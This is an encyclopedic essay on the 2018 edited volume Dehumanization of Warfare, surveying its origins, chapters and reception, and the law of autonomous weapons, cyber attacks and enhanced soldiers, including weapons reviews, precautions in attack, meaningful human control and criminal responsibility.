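# Dehumanization of Warfare (2018), edited by Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, Robert Frau and Tassilo Singer

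## How the book came about, what it claims and how it was received

*Dehumanization of Warfare: Legal Implications of New Weapon Technologies* (Springer, 2018) is a 233-page collection of essays on the law governing weapons that take people out of the fighting. It covers armed robots, vessels without crews and computer programs that sabotage an enemy's machinery. Three international lawyers edited the volume. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg holds a chair in public law, particularly international law, at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder. Robert Frau belonged to the same law faculty, and Tassilo Singer to the University of Passau. Heintschel von Heinegg had already published on sovereignty and neutrality in cyberspace, Frau on drones and unmanned naval systems, and Singer on drones and cyber warfare. They wanted to know whether existing law can govern such weapons or whether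 states need to write more.

### The law in question

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how wars are fought, regardless of who started them or why. Its best-known treaties are the Geneva Conventions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds rules on targeting and weapons, and most of the book's argument depends on four of the protocol's requirements.

Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition depot at the edge of a village. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, so the army may aim at the depot and the soldiers guarding it, but never at the villagers or their houses. Proportionality, under Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol, forbids the strike if the expected harm to the villagers would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage of destroying the ammunition. Precautions in attack, under Article 57,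 require the army to do what is feasible to check that the building is a depot, to choose a weapon that spares the village, and to call the strike off if the facts turn out otherwise. Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new missile. The state must then determine whether the law would prohibit using the missile in some or all circumstances.

Ordinarily, an officer does the checking and weighing. She looks at the images and estimates how many people are in the nearest houses before she decides. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It would find the depot from its own sensor data, perhaps hours after its last instruction. The same duties would apply, but it is less obvious who would be carrying them out and whether a machine can.

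### What the editors mean by "dehumanization"

In *Dehumanization of Warfare*, Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer (2018) use "dehumanization" to mean the "total removal of humans from the navigation, command and decision-making processes" of unmanned systems, and with it the removal of people from hostilities. An army could do this without thinking any less of its enemy, but in most writing about war, to dehumanize people is to treat them as less than human. *De-dehumanization* (Deffenbaugh, 2024) describes this more common sense as the negation of a common humanity and cites research that links it to a higher risk of conflict, more abuses once fighting starts, and wars that are harder to settle.

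The two senses of "dehumanization", removing humans from warfare and making it less humane, are related. Jan Joerden's chapter on ethics opens with a section on the "two meanings" of the word, and Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva called his talk at the conference behind the book "Is increasing dehumanization leading to less humanity in warfare?" Güneysu (2026) describes one possible route from removal to inhumanity in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*. He worries about "moral deskilling". Soldiers acquire military virtues by practising them on the job, so an army that hands the job to machines may slowly lose those virtues, even if it never violates IHL. A legal test applied weapon by weapon would probably not detect this gradual loss.

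Singer and Neugebauer (2015), in *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung*, their German-language report on the conference, group unmanned systems, such as robot tanks, with computer programs, such as viruses, because people have less control over both. Unmanned systems were gaining functions that let them decide more independently of an operator. Computer programs had moved on from collecting information and could now do serious physical damage by sabotaging or taking over control systems, as the Stuxnet malware had done when it wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme.

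The grouping also had a practical use, as Singer and Neugebauer wanted research on unmanned aircraft taken into account in work on cyber operations and unmanned vessels. Views on unmanned aircraft were fairly settled by then. Lawyers broadly treated drones as military aircraft and knew how the principles of IHL applied to them. Views on cyber operations were only starting to form, and hardly anyone had studied unmanned vessels.

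Singer and Neugebauer also remark that scholars had not yet used "dehumanization" as an umbrella term for every weapon system that leaves people limited control or none. Their footnote to this remark cites three earlier works with the word, or its German equivalent, in the title. One is Wagner's *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*, a paper on autonomous weapons that he presented in 2012 and later published as a law-journal article. Wagner argues there that important ethical reasons count against such weapons, and that they make it politically easier to start or prolong a war. The word was therefore already in use for autonomous weapons, and Singer and Neugebauer's addition was to extend it to cyber operations.

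This broad use makes the term "dehumanization" less precise. The definition in the book's description requires total removal and covers only unmanned systems, while the conference report accepts reduced control and includes cyber operations. Neither definition clearly covers a drone flown from a ground station, since a person still decides when to fire. The book also has a long chapter on soldiers physically or mentally enhanced by technology, though these soldiers have not been removed. At the conference, enhancement came up as an alternative to autonomous systems. The term works better as a name for a field of study than as a legal category, and no legal rule depends on whether a given weapon falls under it.

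### From conference to book

Heintschel von Heinegg organised the conference, which took place at the Viadrina on 13 and 14 February 2015. The programme, Europa-Universität Viadrina's *International Conference on the Dehumanization of Warfare* (2015), lists 18 talks in five panels. Most of the speakers were law professors. The others included a roboticist from Karlsruhe, a specialist in digital forensics from Regensburg, a NATO legal adviser and the head of the legal department at the German defence ministry.

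Ten of the 18 talks became chapters. The book arranges them in five parts that follow the panels closely:

- *Dehumanization of Warfare and International Humanitarian Law*, with Yoram Dinstein on autonomous weapons and William Boothby on Article 36
- *Ethical Challenges of Dehumanization*, which consists of Joerden's chapter alone
- *Unmanned Systems in Particular at Sea and Land*, with Georg Heppner and Ruediger Dillmann on mobile robots, Jeffrey Thurnher on precautions in attack, and Heintschel von Heinegg on unmanned maritime systems
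- *Cyber Warfare*, with Stefan Meier on digital forensics and Sigmar Stadlmeier on the law of cyber conflict
- *Specific Aspects of Dehumanization*, with Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner on enhanced soldiers, and Thilo Marauhn on "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep real control over individual attacks

Eight talks have no corresponding chapter in the book. Alex Leveringhaus, of Oxford's politics department, asked what, if anything, makes autonomous weapons objectionable in themselves. Gilles Giacca presented the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Heike Krieger spoke on the human factor in the law of targeting, Paola Gaeta on war crimes and other international crimes, and Terry Gill on distinction in cyber warfare. The other three talks were by Sassòli, Fausto Pocar, then president of the International Institute of Humanitarian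 Law in Sanremo, and Dieter Weingärtner of the defence ministry.

This changed the balance of the collection. Only one of the three talks on ethical, political and practical challenges is in the book. One talk in 2015 was devoted to international criminal law. The 2018 book has no chapter on the subject, though its chapter on enhanced soldiers has a section on individual responsibility. The book also includes fewer people arguing against autonomous weapons as such than the conference audience could have heard.

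Some of the talks changed before publication. Thurnher had announced a talk on "Unmanned (Maritime) Systems" but wrote about autonomous weapons in general. Kleffner gained a co-author, and their chapter became the longest in the book. Marauhn changed his title to "Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law", but the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt still catalogues the chapter under its old title, as Marauhn (2019), *The Notion of Meaningful Human Control*.

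Singer and Neugebauer had expected chapters of 15 to 20 pages and publication in the first half of 2016. Dinstein's chapter has six pages and Boothby's has 32. The e-book appeared on 28 December 2017, the hardcover on 30 January 2018 and a paperback in June 2019.

### The answer of 2015

According to Singer and Neugebauer, the conference's overall finding was that dehumanized warfare falls under the same rules as conventional warfare. IHL has to apply whatever means or method a party uses, and its basic principles keep their meaning. They thought that neither autonomous weapons nor cyber warfare called for new rules at that time.

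Few lawyers would dispute that the old rules apply to new machines, but the claim that those rules are enough is bolder. Opinio Juris' *Rescue at Sea in Armed Conflict* (2025), which analyses the explosive sea drones that Ukraine has used against Russia, also starts from the premise that IHL applies to the use of all weapons in connection with an armed conflict, even though no IHL treaty defines "weapon".

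Singer and Neugebauer support that claim by arguing that any problem lies in the technology. Whether a weapon complies with the law depends on what it can do, so a weapon that falls short does not show that the rules are defective. In the case of the depot, if a machine cannot tell whether the harm to the villagers would be excessive, the proportionality rule already forbids the army to leave that judgement to it. The conference gave Article 36 so much weight because that article obliges a state to find out what a weapon can do before bringing it into service.

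This argument is hard to refute, partly because hardly any fact about a weapon could count against it. However badly a system performs, the fault lies with the system or whoever deployed it, not with the rule. The existing law is complete in one sense, but that doesn't settle whether armies will follow it or whether anyone could show that they had not.

The finding also came with the qualification that some rules need to be interpreted in a way that takes account of the technology. For cyber operations, Singer and Neugebauer recommend going back to the rule's purpose and origins. They list the legal status of data among the open problems. IHL protects civilian objects, and a building is clearly an object, but the drafters of 1977 had no occasion to consider whether a civilian hospital's records are one too, so that wiping them counts as an attack on a civilian object. Attribution, or establishing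 which person or state is responsible for an act, remained technically difficult for cyber attacks.

The speakers did not agree on what "autonomy" means, either, but they agreed that precise legal judgements require a uniform definition with levels and subcategories. The lack of one somewhat weakens the headline claim that existing law deals satisfactorily with autonomous weapons, because which weapons the claim covers depends on where autonomy begins.

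The conference report is not quite consistent about the human role in using autonomous weapons. According to the main text, human action *always* stands behind their use, even if a person only specifies the area and the task or gives the order to start. This supports the conclusion that international criminal law faces no special difficulty. According to the abstract at the end, however, human action is *missing* once technology takes people out of the loop altogether, and serious ethical concerns may follow. The two passages may refer to different stages of technology, one existing and one still to come. But they disagree about the weapons that the word "dehumanization" fits best, and the main text's "always" is too strong if the abstract is right.

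Singer and Neugebauer write that ethical objections have no legal force of their own and can influence a legal assessment only to a degree, through the way lawyers interpret a rule. States can also respond politically, by agreeing to ban systems they find intolerable. Some participants went further than the overall finding and proposed banning systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Questions for later research include how moral concerns can and should enter the interpretation of IHL, and how to assess dehumanized warfare under human rights law.

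Singer and Neugebauer concluded only that the law sufficed for the weapons of 2015. Far-reaching autonomy had yet to be developed, and they expected growing capabilities to raise new legal questions, such as whether a machine can make value judgements and weigh proportionality at all. They wanted lawyers to keep checking the field against new developments.

It is harder to establish how much of this the editors still believed in 2018. The questions in the book's description are nearly the same as those of the conference: which rules are relevant, whether their interpretation needs review, and whether "further and adapted regulation" is necessary. The editors' answers should be in their Introduction (the first eleven pages) and Concluding Remarks (about a dozen pages), but Springer keeps both behind a paywall, and the open table of contents gives no section headings for either. The conference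 report is therefore the fullest public statement of the answer. It is a good guide to where the editors started, since one of them organised the event and another co-wrote the report, but it cannot establish what they concluded by 2018. In his chapter, *Unmanned Maritime Systems*, the editor Heintschel von Heinegg calls the legal status of such vessels "unsettled".

### Reception

The book attracted little public notice. A blog that tracks new work in international law announced it on 7 February 2018 and listed the chapters without comment. No review of the book has been found in law, military or peace-research journals in English or German.

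Singer and Neugebauer had hoped the results would influence the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Several speakers were taking part in those talks, as experts or participants, and the two thought it quite likely that results would be taken up there. They added that nobody could judge the actual effect before the detailed chapters were out.

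The term saw limited use after the collection appeared. In January 2019 Springer published a monograph by Singer with the same German title as the conference report, *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung*. One of its chapters, Singer (2019), *Kapitel XI Einsatzrecht Teil II*, applies the law on the use of weapons to dehumanized warfare. Elsewhere, "dehumanization" is still more strongly associated with its older meaning, seeing other people as less than human. The Polish political-science article *(De)humanizacja w procesach dezintegracji i reintegracji* cites the 2018 collection alongside several papers by the psychologist Nick Haslam, who studies how people come to see others this way.

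## Autonomous weapons, legal review and human control

If existing law is enough for weapons that pick their own targets, someone still has to apply it. The first chance to do so is the Article 36 review, years before any battle. Yoram Dinstein opens the book with a short chapter on autonomous weapons and IHL in general. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, then discusses the review.

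### What reviewers ask

The section headings in *Dehumanization of Warfare* show that Boothby begins his discussion of legal review by asking whether the "depersonalisation" of warfare raises a legal issue in itself. He then covers ethics, the law that reviewers must apply and the criteria they should use, before turning to particular technologies. Remotely piloted aircraft get about one page and autonomous weapons about seven.

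The questions that reviewers must answer help to explain that imbalance. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, puts them in order. Reviewers first establish whether Article 36 applies, which depends on whether they are looking at a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Next they look for a specific rule that prohibits or restricts it. If they find none, they turn to general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge the normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse. Because the article says "in some or all circumstances", they can also approve a weapon with conditions. For instance, they might approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against empty vehicles but not against people.

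A remotely piloted drone is fairly easy to review legally. No treaty bans it, its missiles are often the same ones that crewed aircraft fire, and a person watching a screen decides whether to attack. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons either, so their review depends almost entirely on the general rules of the law of war. But whether an attack is indiscriminate or excessive usually depends on the circumstances at the time, and the law leaves that judgement to the commander. When software selects the target, reviewers have to estimate in advance how well it will make that judgement.

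Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The legal reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it. Buchan sees the review as a way to inform commanders as well as to approve or reject a weapon.

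AI makes the reviewer's estimate less reliable. A neural network may perform well in every trial without its developers knowing why, and Buchan warns that its compliance then "may be more luck than judgement". Its training data may be limited or biased, and if it keeps learning in the field, it may behave in ways that no test covered. An enemy can also exploit it, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan makes engineers responsible for satisfying reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to limit it to defence or stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or reject it.

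Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat the legal review of a weapon. Buchan would require a new review when the weapon changes materially or when the state's obligations under international law change, but he rejects continuous review. Giving network defence software the ability to strike back is a material change, but making a drone lighter is not. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. For a weapon that keeps learning, the Australian approach looks safer, because the weapon may change materially without anyone modifying it, and nobody would notice without checking.

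### Would states let a review stop them?

Singer and Neugebauer record that conference participants saw a danger in immature, partly autonomous technology but disagreed about whether Article 36 could keep it off the battlefield, which became a *Glaubensfrage*, a matter of faith. The doubters pointed to numerous states that had shown they were willing to override such restrictions and build whatever was technically possible. On a later panel, others were confident that states would be both able and willing to ensure respect for IHL.

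The limited evidence supports the doubters. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Two of those countries, the United States and Israel, are not parties, and the United States says it reviews weapons as a matter of policy, without accepting that customary law requires it. States also tend, understandably, to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell a rigorous review from a formality. This is a serious weakness in the conference's legal answer, which relied heavily on Article 36.

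### Five precautions and one rocket launcher

Even a weapon that passes its review can be used unlawfully. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, asks in his chapter whether a state could use autonomous weapons in an international armed conflict and still take the precautions that Article 57 requires. He discusses five of them. An invented case helps to show what each involves.

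An army sends a drone to find and destroy a truck-mounted rocket launcher in an area of 25 square kilometres. The drone can circle for two hours, and nobody controls it after launch.

The army must do everything feasible to verify the target, meaning everything practicable in the circumstances. A rocket launcher resembles a lorry carrying pipes, so the drone needs sensors that can distinguish the two, and the commander needs some reason to trust those sensors in that landscape. If a crewed aircraft could easily take a second look, the army can hardly argue that the drone's check was all that was feasible.

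Article 57 requires an attacker to suspend or cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a bus stops beside the launcher, a pilot with a live picture would see it. The drone has to detect the bus without help, recognise what it means and break off the attack. This duty is probably the hardest of the five to hand over to a machine.

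The duty to warn is easier to meet. An attacker must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A launcher's crew would drive it away if warned, so the army will often have a good reason to give no warning, just as it would if it attacked with a piloted aircraft.

If the drone finds two launchers, one in an open field and one beside a farm, and destroying either would bring a similar military advantage, the army must attack the one where a strike would endanger civilians less. Software can count the people near each launcher, but it is much less likely to detect that the one by the farm is about to fire on a town, which would make destroying that launcher a much greater military advantage. Thurnher notes that the United States has disputed whether this rule is part of customary law.

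Finally, the army must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. People make most of these choices before launch, when they pick the warhead, the area and the hour, and decide whether to send an autonomous drone. Thurnher expects such systems to be exceptionally precise and to react very fast. If he is right, this precaution could sometimes favour using them. Another argument for them, made at the conference, was that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can risk a closer look before it fires.

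Thurnher concludes that the concerns about precautions are valid but that autonomous weapons will likely be lawful to use "under many circumstances". The launcher example supports this moderate claim. The drone could meet all five duties in an empty desert with the technology of 2015, but in a town the second duty alone might rule out its use.

### Can a machine weigh lives against advantage?

Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argues that good sensors would not solve the problem. In its 2012 report, which Thurnher quotes, it claims that nobody could program a weapon to "duplicate the psychological processes in human judgment" needed for proportionality. A speaker at the conference also doubted that any artificial system would ever manage the weighing that Article 51(5)(b) requires.

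The objection is strong when the drone must respond to a changing situation without human involvement. It is weaker if it means that only a human mind can comply with the rule, because the rule prohibits attacks based on their expected harm and advantage and does not specify how the attacker must think. A commander can do some of the weighing before launch by setting a limit on expected civilian deaths. Suppose the drone's software estimates a 30 per cent chance that four farm workers are in a barn beside the launcher, and that the blast would kill half of the people inside. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the drone would attack if the limit were 1 but not if it were 0.5.

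Several participants in Frankfurt an der Oder attributed the difficulty to binary code. Singer and Neugebauer report the claim that it is inherently incapable of evaluating and weighing, and a related proposal to ban unpredictable systems at least until somebody can translate the elements of weighing into binary code. The claim is wrong about binary code. A single binary digit has only two values, but ten can distinguish 1,024 grades and twenty can distinguish more than a million, so a computer can represent harm, advantage and uncertainty as finely as anyone likes, and any phone can run the calculation above.

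The calculation does not show where the limit came from. There is no agreed rate for weighing a farm worker's life against a rocket launcher, and human commanders don't have one either. They are expected to use their judgement and give reasons afterwards. A limit set at noon may also be wrong by two o'clock if the launcher has broken down and destroying it no longer achieves much. A programmer does not have to write the limit as a formula. Engineers could instead train a neural network on many past decisions by experienced officers, but they would then face the problem Buchan describes and might be unable to explain why its answers were right. The critics would have a stronger case if they based it on reliability and outdated information rather than on binary code.

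### Weapons that surprise their users

Two proposals to ban different kinds of system came up at the conference. One would prohibit systems that can teach themselves something nobody foresaw. The other would prohibit autonomous systems so unpredictable that nobody can guarantee they will behave lawfully. According to Singer and Neugebauer, the second proposal was based on the argument that IHL is made for human beings and presupposes weapons whose effects they can calculate, so nobody can legally assess the behaviour of an incalculable machine.

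A ban on self-teaching weapons would not cover a neural network that an army trains and then freezes before deployment, though the network may still make errors on a street unlike any in its training data. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover that case, but it would need a threshold, since artillery shells also scatter and nobody considers artillery unlawful. Article 36 reviews could achieve the same result weapon by weapon, but most states apparently do not carry them out, and a ban would not depend on them.

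A third argument for prohibition was that a machine cannot refuse an order. Its supporters regarded the ability to refuse as indispensable to a minimum of humanity in war. They even suggested that one biological purpose of post-traumatic stress disorder is to prevent unethical acts, and that armies would evade this check by sending machines. That suggestion is doubtful, because the disorder also affects survivors of accidents and assaults who did nothing wrong. Opponents replied that the law has already absorbed so much of ethics that a machine only has to obey the law. This reply addresses unlawful orders, but not lawful orders that are still appalling, where a soldier might hesitate.

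### Meaningful human control

Campaigners had a simpler demand, "meaningful human control". Marauhn is suspicious of the phrase. His chapter begins with "the politics of terminology" and ends with the "contextual application of the law" as the way to meet the challenge of autonomous weapons. The conference report takes the same position without naming a speaker: the concept is not useful as a standard in IHL, and existing rules already cover attacks far removed in time and place from the human decision.

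Marauhn discusses predictability and intent as elements of human control, both of which lawyers already ask about. For the drone, the contextual approach would mean asking what the commander could foresee when she launched it and what she meant it to hit. She can foresee a great deal over a desert with no traffic, even two hours ahead, but not over a market town, where the existing rules on distinction and precautions would already forbid the launch. On this view, the word "meaningful" adds nothing a lawyer can use, and states can all endorse it while meaning different things.

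The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini have tried to define what human control should involve. They give the person in control three roles: to stop a malfunctioning weapon before it hits civilians, to be someone others can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. The level of control required would vary with the weapon and its mission, with strict control as the default.

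IHL already pursues the first of these aims. The moral task is different because it would rule out the desert strike even if every legal precaution succeeded. Its strongest basis in existing law is the Martens Clause, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty covers their case. Some lawyers argue that a weapon can violate the clause itself. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this view and uses the clause only to interpret other rules. German constitutional law also came up at the conference as a possible basis, on the argument that a state reduces a person to an object when it uses algorithms and probability to decide whether that person lives or dies.

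Later lawyers have not settled the matter. Brenneke holds that humans must stay "in or on the loop", either approving each attack or at least supervising and being able to intervene, because otherwise nobody can ensure compliance with the law. Beck and Barlag, in *Humanity in War?*, also cite doubts about compliance as a reason to regulate. Buchan is closer to Thurnher, since he regards constant human control as one of several conditions a reviewer might impose. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, examines autonomous weapons under human rights law as well as IHL, a question the conference had left for later.

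The two camps would probably reach the same verdict on most weapons. They disagree about a reliable machine used where it can do little harm, because they differ on whether a person should still make the decision as a matter of principle. Marauhn is right that "meaningful human control" is a political phrase, but many rules of IHL were also political before states wrote them down.

### From the robots of 2015 to the Geneva talks of 2026

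Some of the book's statements about technology are now more dated than others. Georg Heppner and Ruediger Dillmann illustrate the autonomy of mobile robots with KAIRO III, a snake-like inspection robot, and CoCar, a self-driving research car, and draw lessons from each. Neither is a weapon, so experience with them doesn't show how a machine would cope with an enemy trying to fool it.

Thurnher relied on assurances from 2012 and 2013 that the US Department of Defense had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons, other than human-supervised ones for local defence. A British minister likewise said there were no plans for systems that "operate without human intervention". Thurnher also cited the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who doubted in 2011 that AI would achieve human-like abilities within 15 years. That period ended in 2026, and Sharkey now seems to have underestimated the progress of AI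 in general.

Activists say that some forces have used armed drones that can strike independently, though these have not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). AI has spread faster in systems that advise people. Israel's Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, and human analysts then check them. Buchan argues that Article 36 covers such systems too, because they feed directly into targeting. A person still makes the decision, as with a piloted drone, but an analyst who checks a long list in a hurry may exercise less judgement than that implies.

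Diplomats have moved more slowly. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the convention's review conference in November 2026, warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

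The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last days. He writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and his headline is partisan, but his account of the drafts is detailed. The proposal changed from negotiating a binding protocol to negotiating an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

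The delegates also argued over the question the conference had tried to answer in 2015. Løvold reports that under one draft, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". A lawyer who thinks the existing rules are sufficient could sign that, and might even welcome it, because a written agreement on what precautions mean for a drone with no pilot would leave less to secret national reviews. The final text does not settle the instrument's content or legal force. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention.

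## Responsibility for drone strikes, cyber attacks and enhanced soldiers

A rule about weapons does little good unless someone is held responsible for breaking it. Suppose a drone crew fires at a pickup truck because software has matched the driver's phone to an enemy commander, but the driver is a farmer who bought the phone second-hand. One question is whether the crew were allowed to fire, given what they knew. Another is whether the strike was the act of the pilot, the analyst who passed on the match, or the officer who approved it.

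In *Dehumanization*, Joerden, a professor of criminal law at the Viadrina, distinguishes two kinds of rules. "Evaluation rules" make conduct obligatory, forbidden or permitted. "Imputation rules" determine whether the conduct was a particular person's act, so that the person can be held responsible for it. Imputation has to come first because a prohibition must apply to somebody; a tree that falls on a farmer has broken no rule. If an autonomous drone selected a truck as its target hours after launch, the pilot, the analyst and the officer could each say that they had never chosen it. Joerden worries that people might escape responsibility this way when they do not deserve to.

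According to Singer and Neugebauer, speakers at the 2015 conference argued that a person who hands the decision to a machine becomes responsible, by doing so, for whatever follows until the operation is over. Someone who deliberately gives up control by sending out a weapon that learns for itself cannot use the loss of control as an excuse.

That closes much of the gap, but it does not make the commander a war criminal. In *Soldier 2.0*, Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016) set out the usual mental requirement in the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. She must mean to cause the death or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who thought there was one chance in twenty that the drone would hit a civilian meets neither condition. The conference left open how far international criminal law covers people who foresee a death and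 accept it, or who are merely reckless. Her state may still be responsible for a wrong to the farmer's family, even if no individual can be prosecuted, because state responsibility does not generally depend on what anyone intended or knew.

### Which killings are wrong in themselves?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant listed things that no state should do even in war, such as employing assassins and poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason on the enemy's side. He argued that these acts destroy the trust enemies need to make peace. Joerden uses the list to look for killings that evaluation rules should forbid whatever the weapon. He thinks the list would still be widely accepted, except for Kant's objection to spying, which nobody proposes to ban.

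Joerden turns to German criminal law for a sharper test, because it separates murder from other intentional killing. It is murder to kill out of greed or for pleasure, to kill in order to commit or conceal another crime, or to kill cruelly, by stealth or by means that endanger the public. He argues that war cannot justify these killings either. He admits that the provision dates from the Nazi period and reflects an interest in types of offender rather than in offences. He relies on the moral distinction behind it and does not propose trying soldiers under it.

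A killer acts by stealth if he exploits the fact that his victim expects no attack and therefore cannot defend himself. Taken literally, this test would cover a drone strike, because the man in the truck can neither see nor hear an aircraft several kilometres up. But it would also condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare, such as sniper attacks and the bombing of barracks where soldiers are asleep.

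Joerden's remarks on self-defence suggest how to narrow the concept of stealth. An attacker cannot complain of stealth when the victim hits back by surprise, because he has to expect a reaction. An enemy commander likewise knows that the other side may try to kill him at any time. The analogy is imperfect, since a soldier who obeys the laws of war does nothing illegal, but it separates the commander from the farmer, who had no reason to expect a missile. Many German scholars would also require a betrayal of trust, which pretending to surrender in order to shoot involves but hardly any drone strike does. On this reading, murder law comes close to Kant's list.

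None of this is specific to drones. Whether an attack meets the test of endangering the public depends more on the choice of missile than on whether there is a pilot on board. Joerden is stricter than IHL about bystanders, though. The proportionality rule permits some civilian deaths, and he finds unconvincing the common defence that the attacker does not intend those deaths and only accepts them as a by-product of killing combatants.

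### The person as an object

There is also the argument from the German constitution that killing by algorithm treats a person as an object. This objection would remain even if the drone had killed the right man and everyone knew who was responsible. Renic and Schwarz (2023) defend the idea more fully in *Crimes of Dispassion*.

For Renic and Schwarz, the wrong lies in how an autonomous weapon selects its target. An autonomous drone may carry the same missile as a piloted one and cause the same injuries, but its image-recognition software represents a person as an array of numbers for the brightness and colour of pixels. The software compares the array with patterns learned from labelled pictures and returns a percentage, and above some threshold the person becomes a target. Nothing particular to that person affects the result unless it is among the features the software uses. Renic and Schwarz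 quote the lawyer Christof Heyns, who objected that the target cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity when there is only a machine on the other side.

They argue that the people who do the killing also suffer. Operators defer to a system that seems to know better than they do, and they concentrate on small technical tasks until they stop asking what is right or wrong. The historical evidence includes the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured success by body count, which rewarded killing anyone who looked like an enemy. An intelligence source said that a person hunted by American drones was "just a 'selector' to an analyst".

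However, people ran both of those systems, so the examples are good evidence that organised killing can strip its targets of individuality, but much weaker evidence that removing the last human makes this worse. Renic and Schwarz reply that humans often fail to recognise a person's moral worth, whereas an autonomous weapon lacks the capacity to, but an artillery shell lacks that capacity too. Their argument seems strongest where software infers who somebody is from his phone and movements, and weakest where it recognises a tank. They too consider the problem worst in counterterrorism and urban fighting.

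The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has taken up the objection, warning in 2024 that remote weapons reduce people "to data points", as Lushenko (2025) recalls in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, argues that frameworks for assigning responsibility rest on an illusion of human oversight, because the systems operate beyond human cognition and speed up lethal action. If that is right, an army could name a responsible operator for every strike even though the operator never had a real chance to intervene.

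### What digital evidence can prove

After the strike on the truck, people could at least find out which air force had fired, but the victim of a cyber attack may not know who attacked. Meier (2018), in *Digital Forensics*, explains how investigators use the traces that computers leave to work out what happened and who did it. According to the textbook chapter *Reconstructing Digital Evidence* (2011), specialists can match a photograph to the individual camera that took it, and some colour printers put their serial number on each page in tiny yellow dots. Such traces can identify a machine, but they don't establish who was using it or whom that person worked for.

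Digital evidence is also volatile and easy to manipulate, which Meier treats as separate problems. A computer loses the contents of its working memory when it is switched off, and servers overwrite old logs, so the evidence may be gone before anyone looks for it. The surviving evidence may be false, because an intruder with full access can change a timestamp or plant a few words in another country's language. Investigators can copy a disk and compute a short code from its contents. Computing the code again will reveal whether anyone has since altered the copy, but not whether the data were genuine when the investigators arrived.

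Meier applies this to two kinds of attack. In a malware attack, investigators may recover the program and study it. Stuxnet reported each newly infected computer to one of two internet domains, which were hosted in Malaysia and Denmark. The servers' locations don't show that either country attacked Iran, since anyone can rent a server abroad. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, thousands of infected computers flood a website with requests until it stops working. The traffic leads back to the owners of those computers, who are usually victims themselves. Investigators then have to find the server controlling those computers, and then the person behind it, who may have reached it through several other hijacked machines.

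Identifying who carried out a cyber attack does not settle whether a state is legally responsible for it. A state is responsible for the acts of its own soldiers and officials, even when they exceed their instructions. It is generally responsible for private hackers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Singer and Neugebauer thought there was still too little state practice to say what the criteria for cyber operations should be.

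More autonomous malware could be harder to trace. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, point out that Stuxnet needed human help to get into the Iranian plant's system but then manipulated data there without live instructions. They call it arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on what one means by "weapon". A program that never contacted its makers would leave investigators fewer leads than Stuxnet did. Liivoja and Väljataga also complain that lawyers have discussed cyber operations and autonomous systems separately, and that diplomats have carefully avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. The Frankfurt an der Oder conference deserves some credit for considering the two subjects together six years earlier.

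### When a cyber operation counts as force

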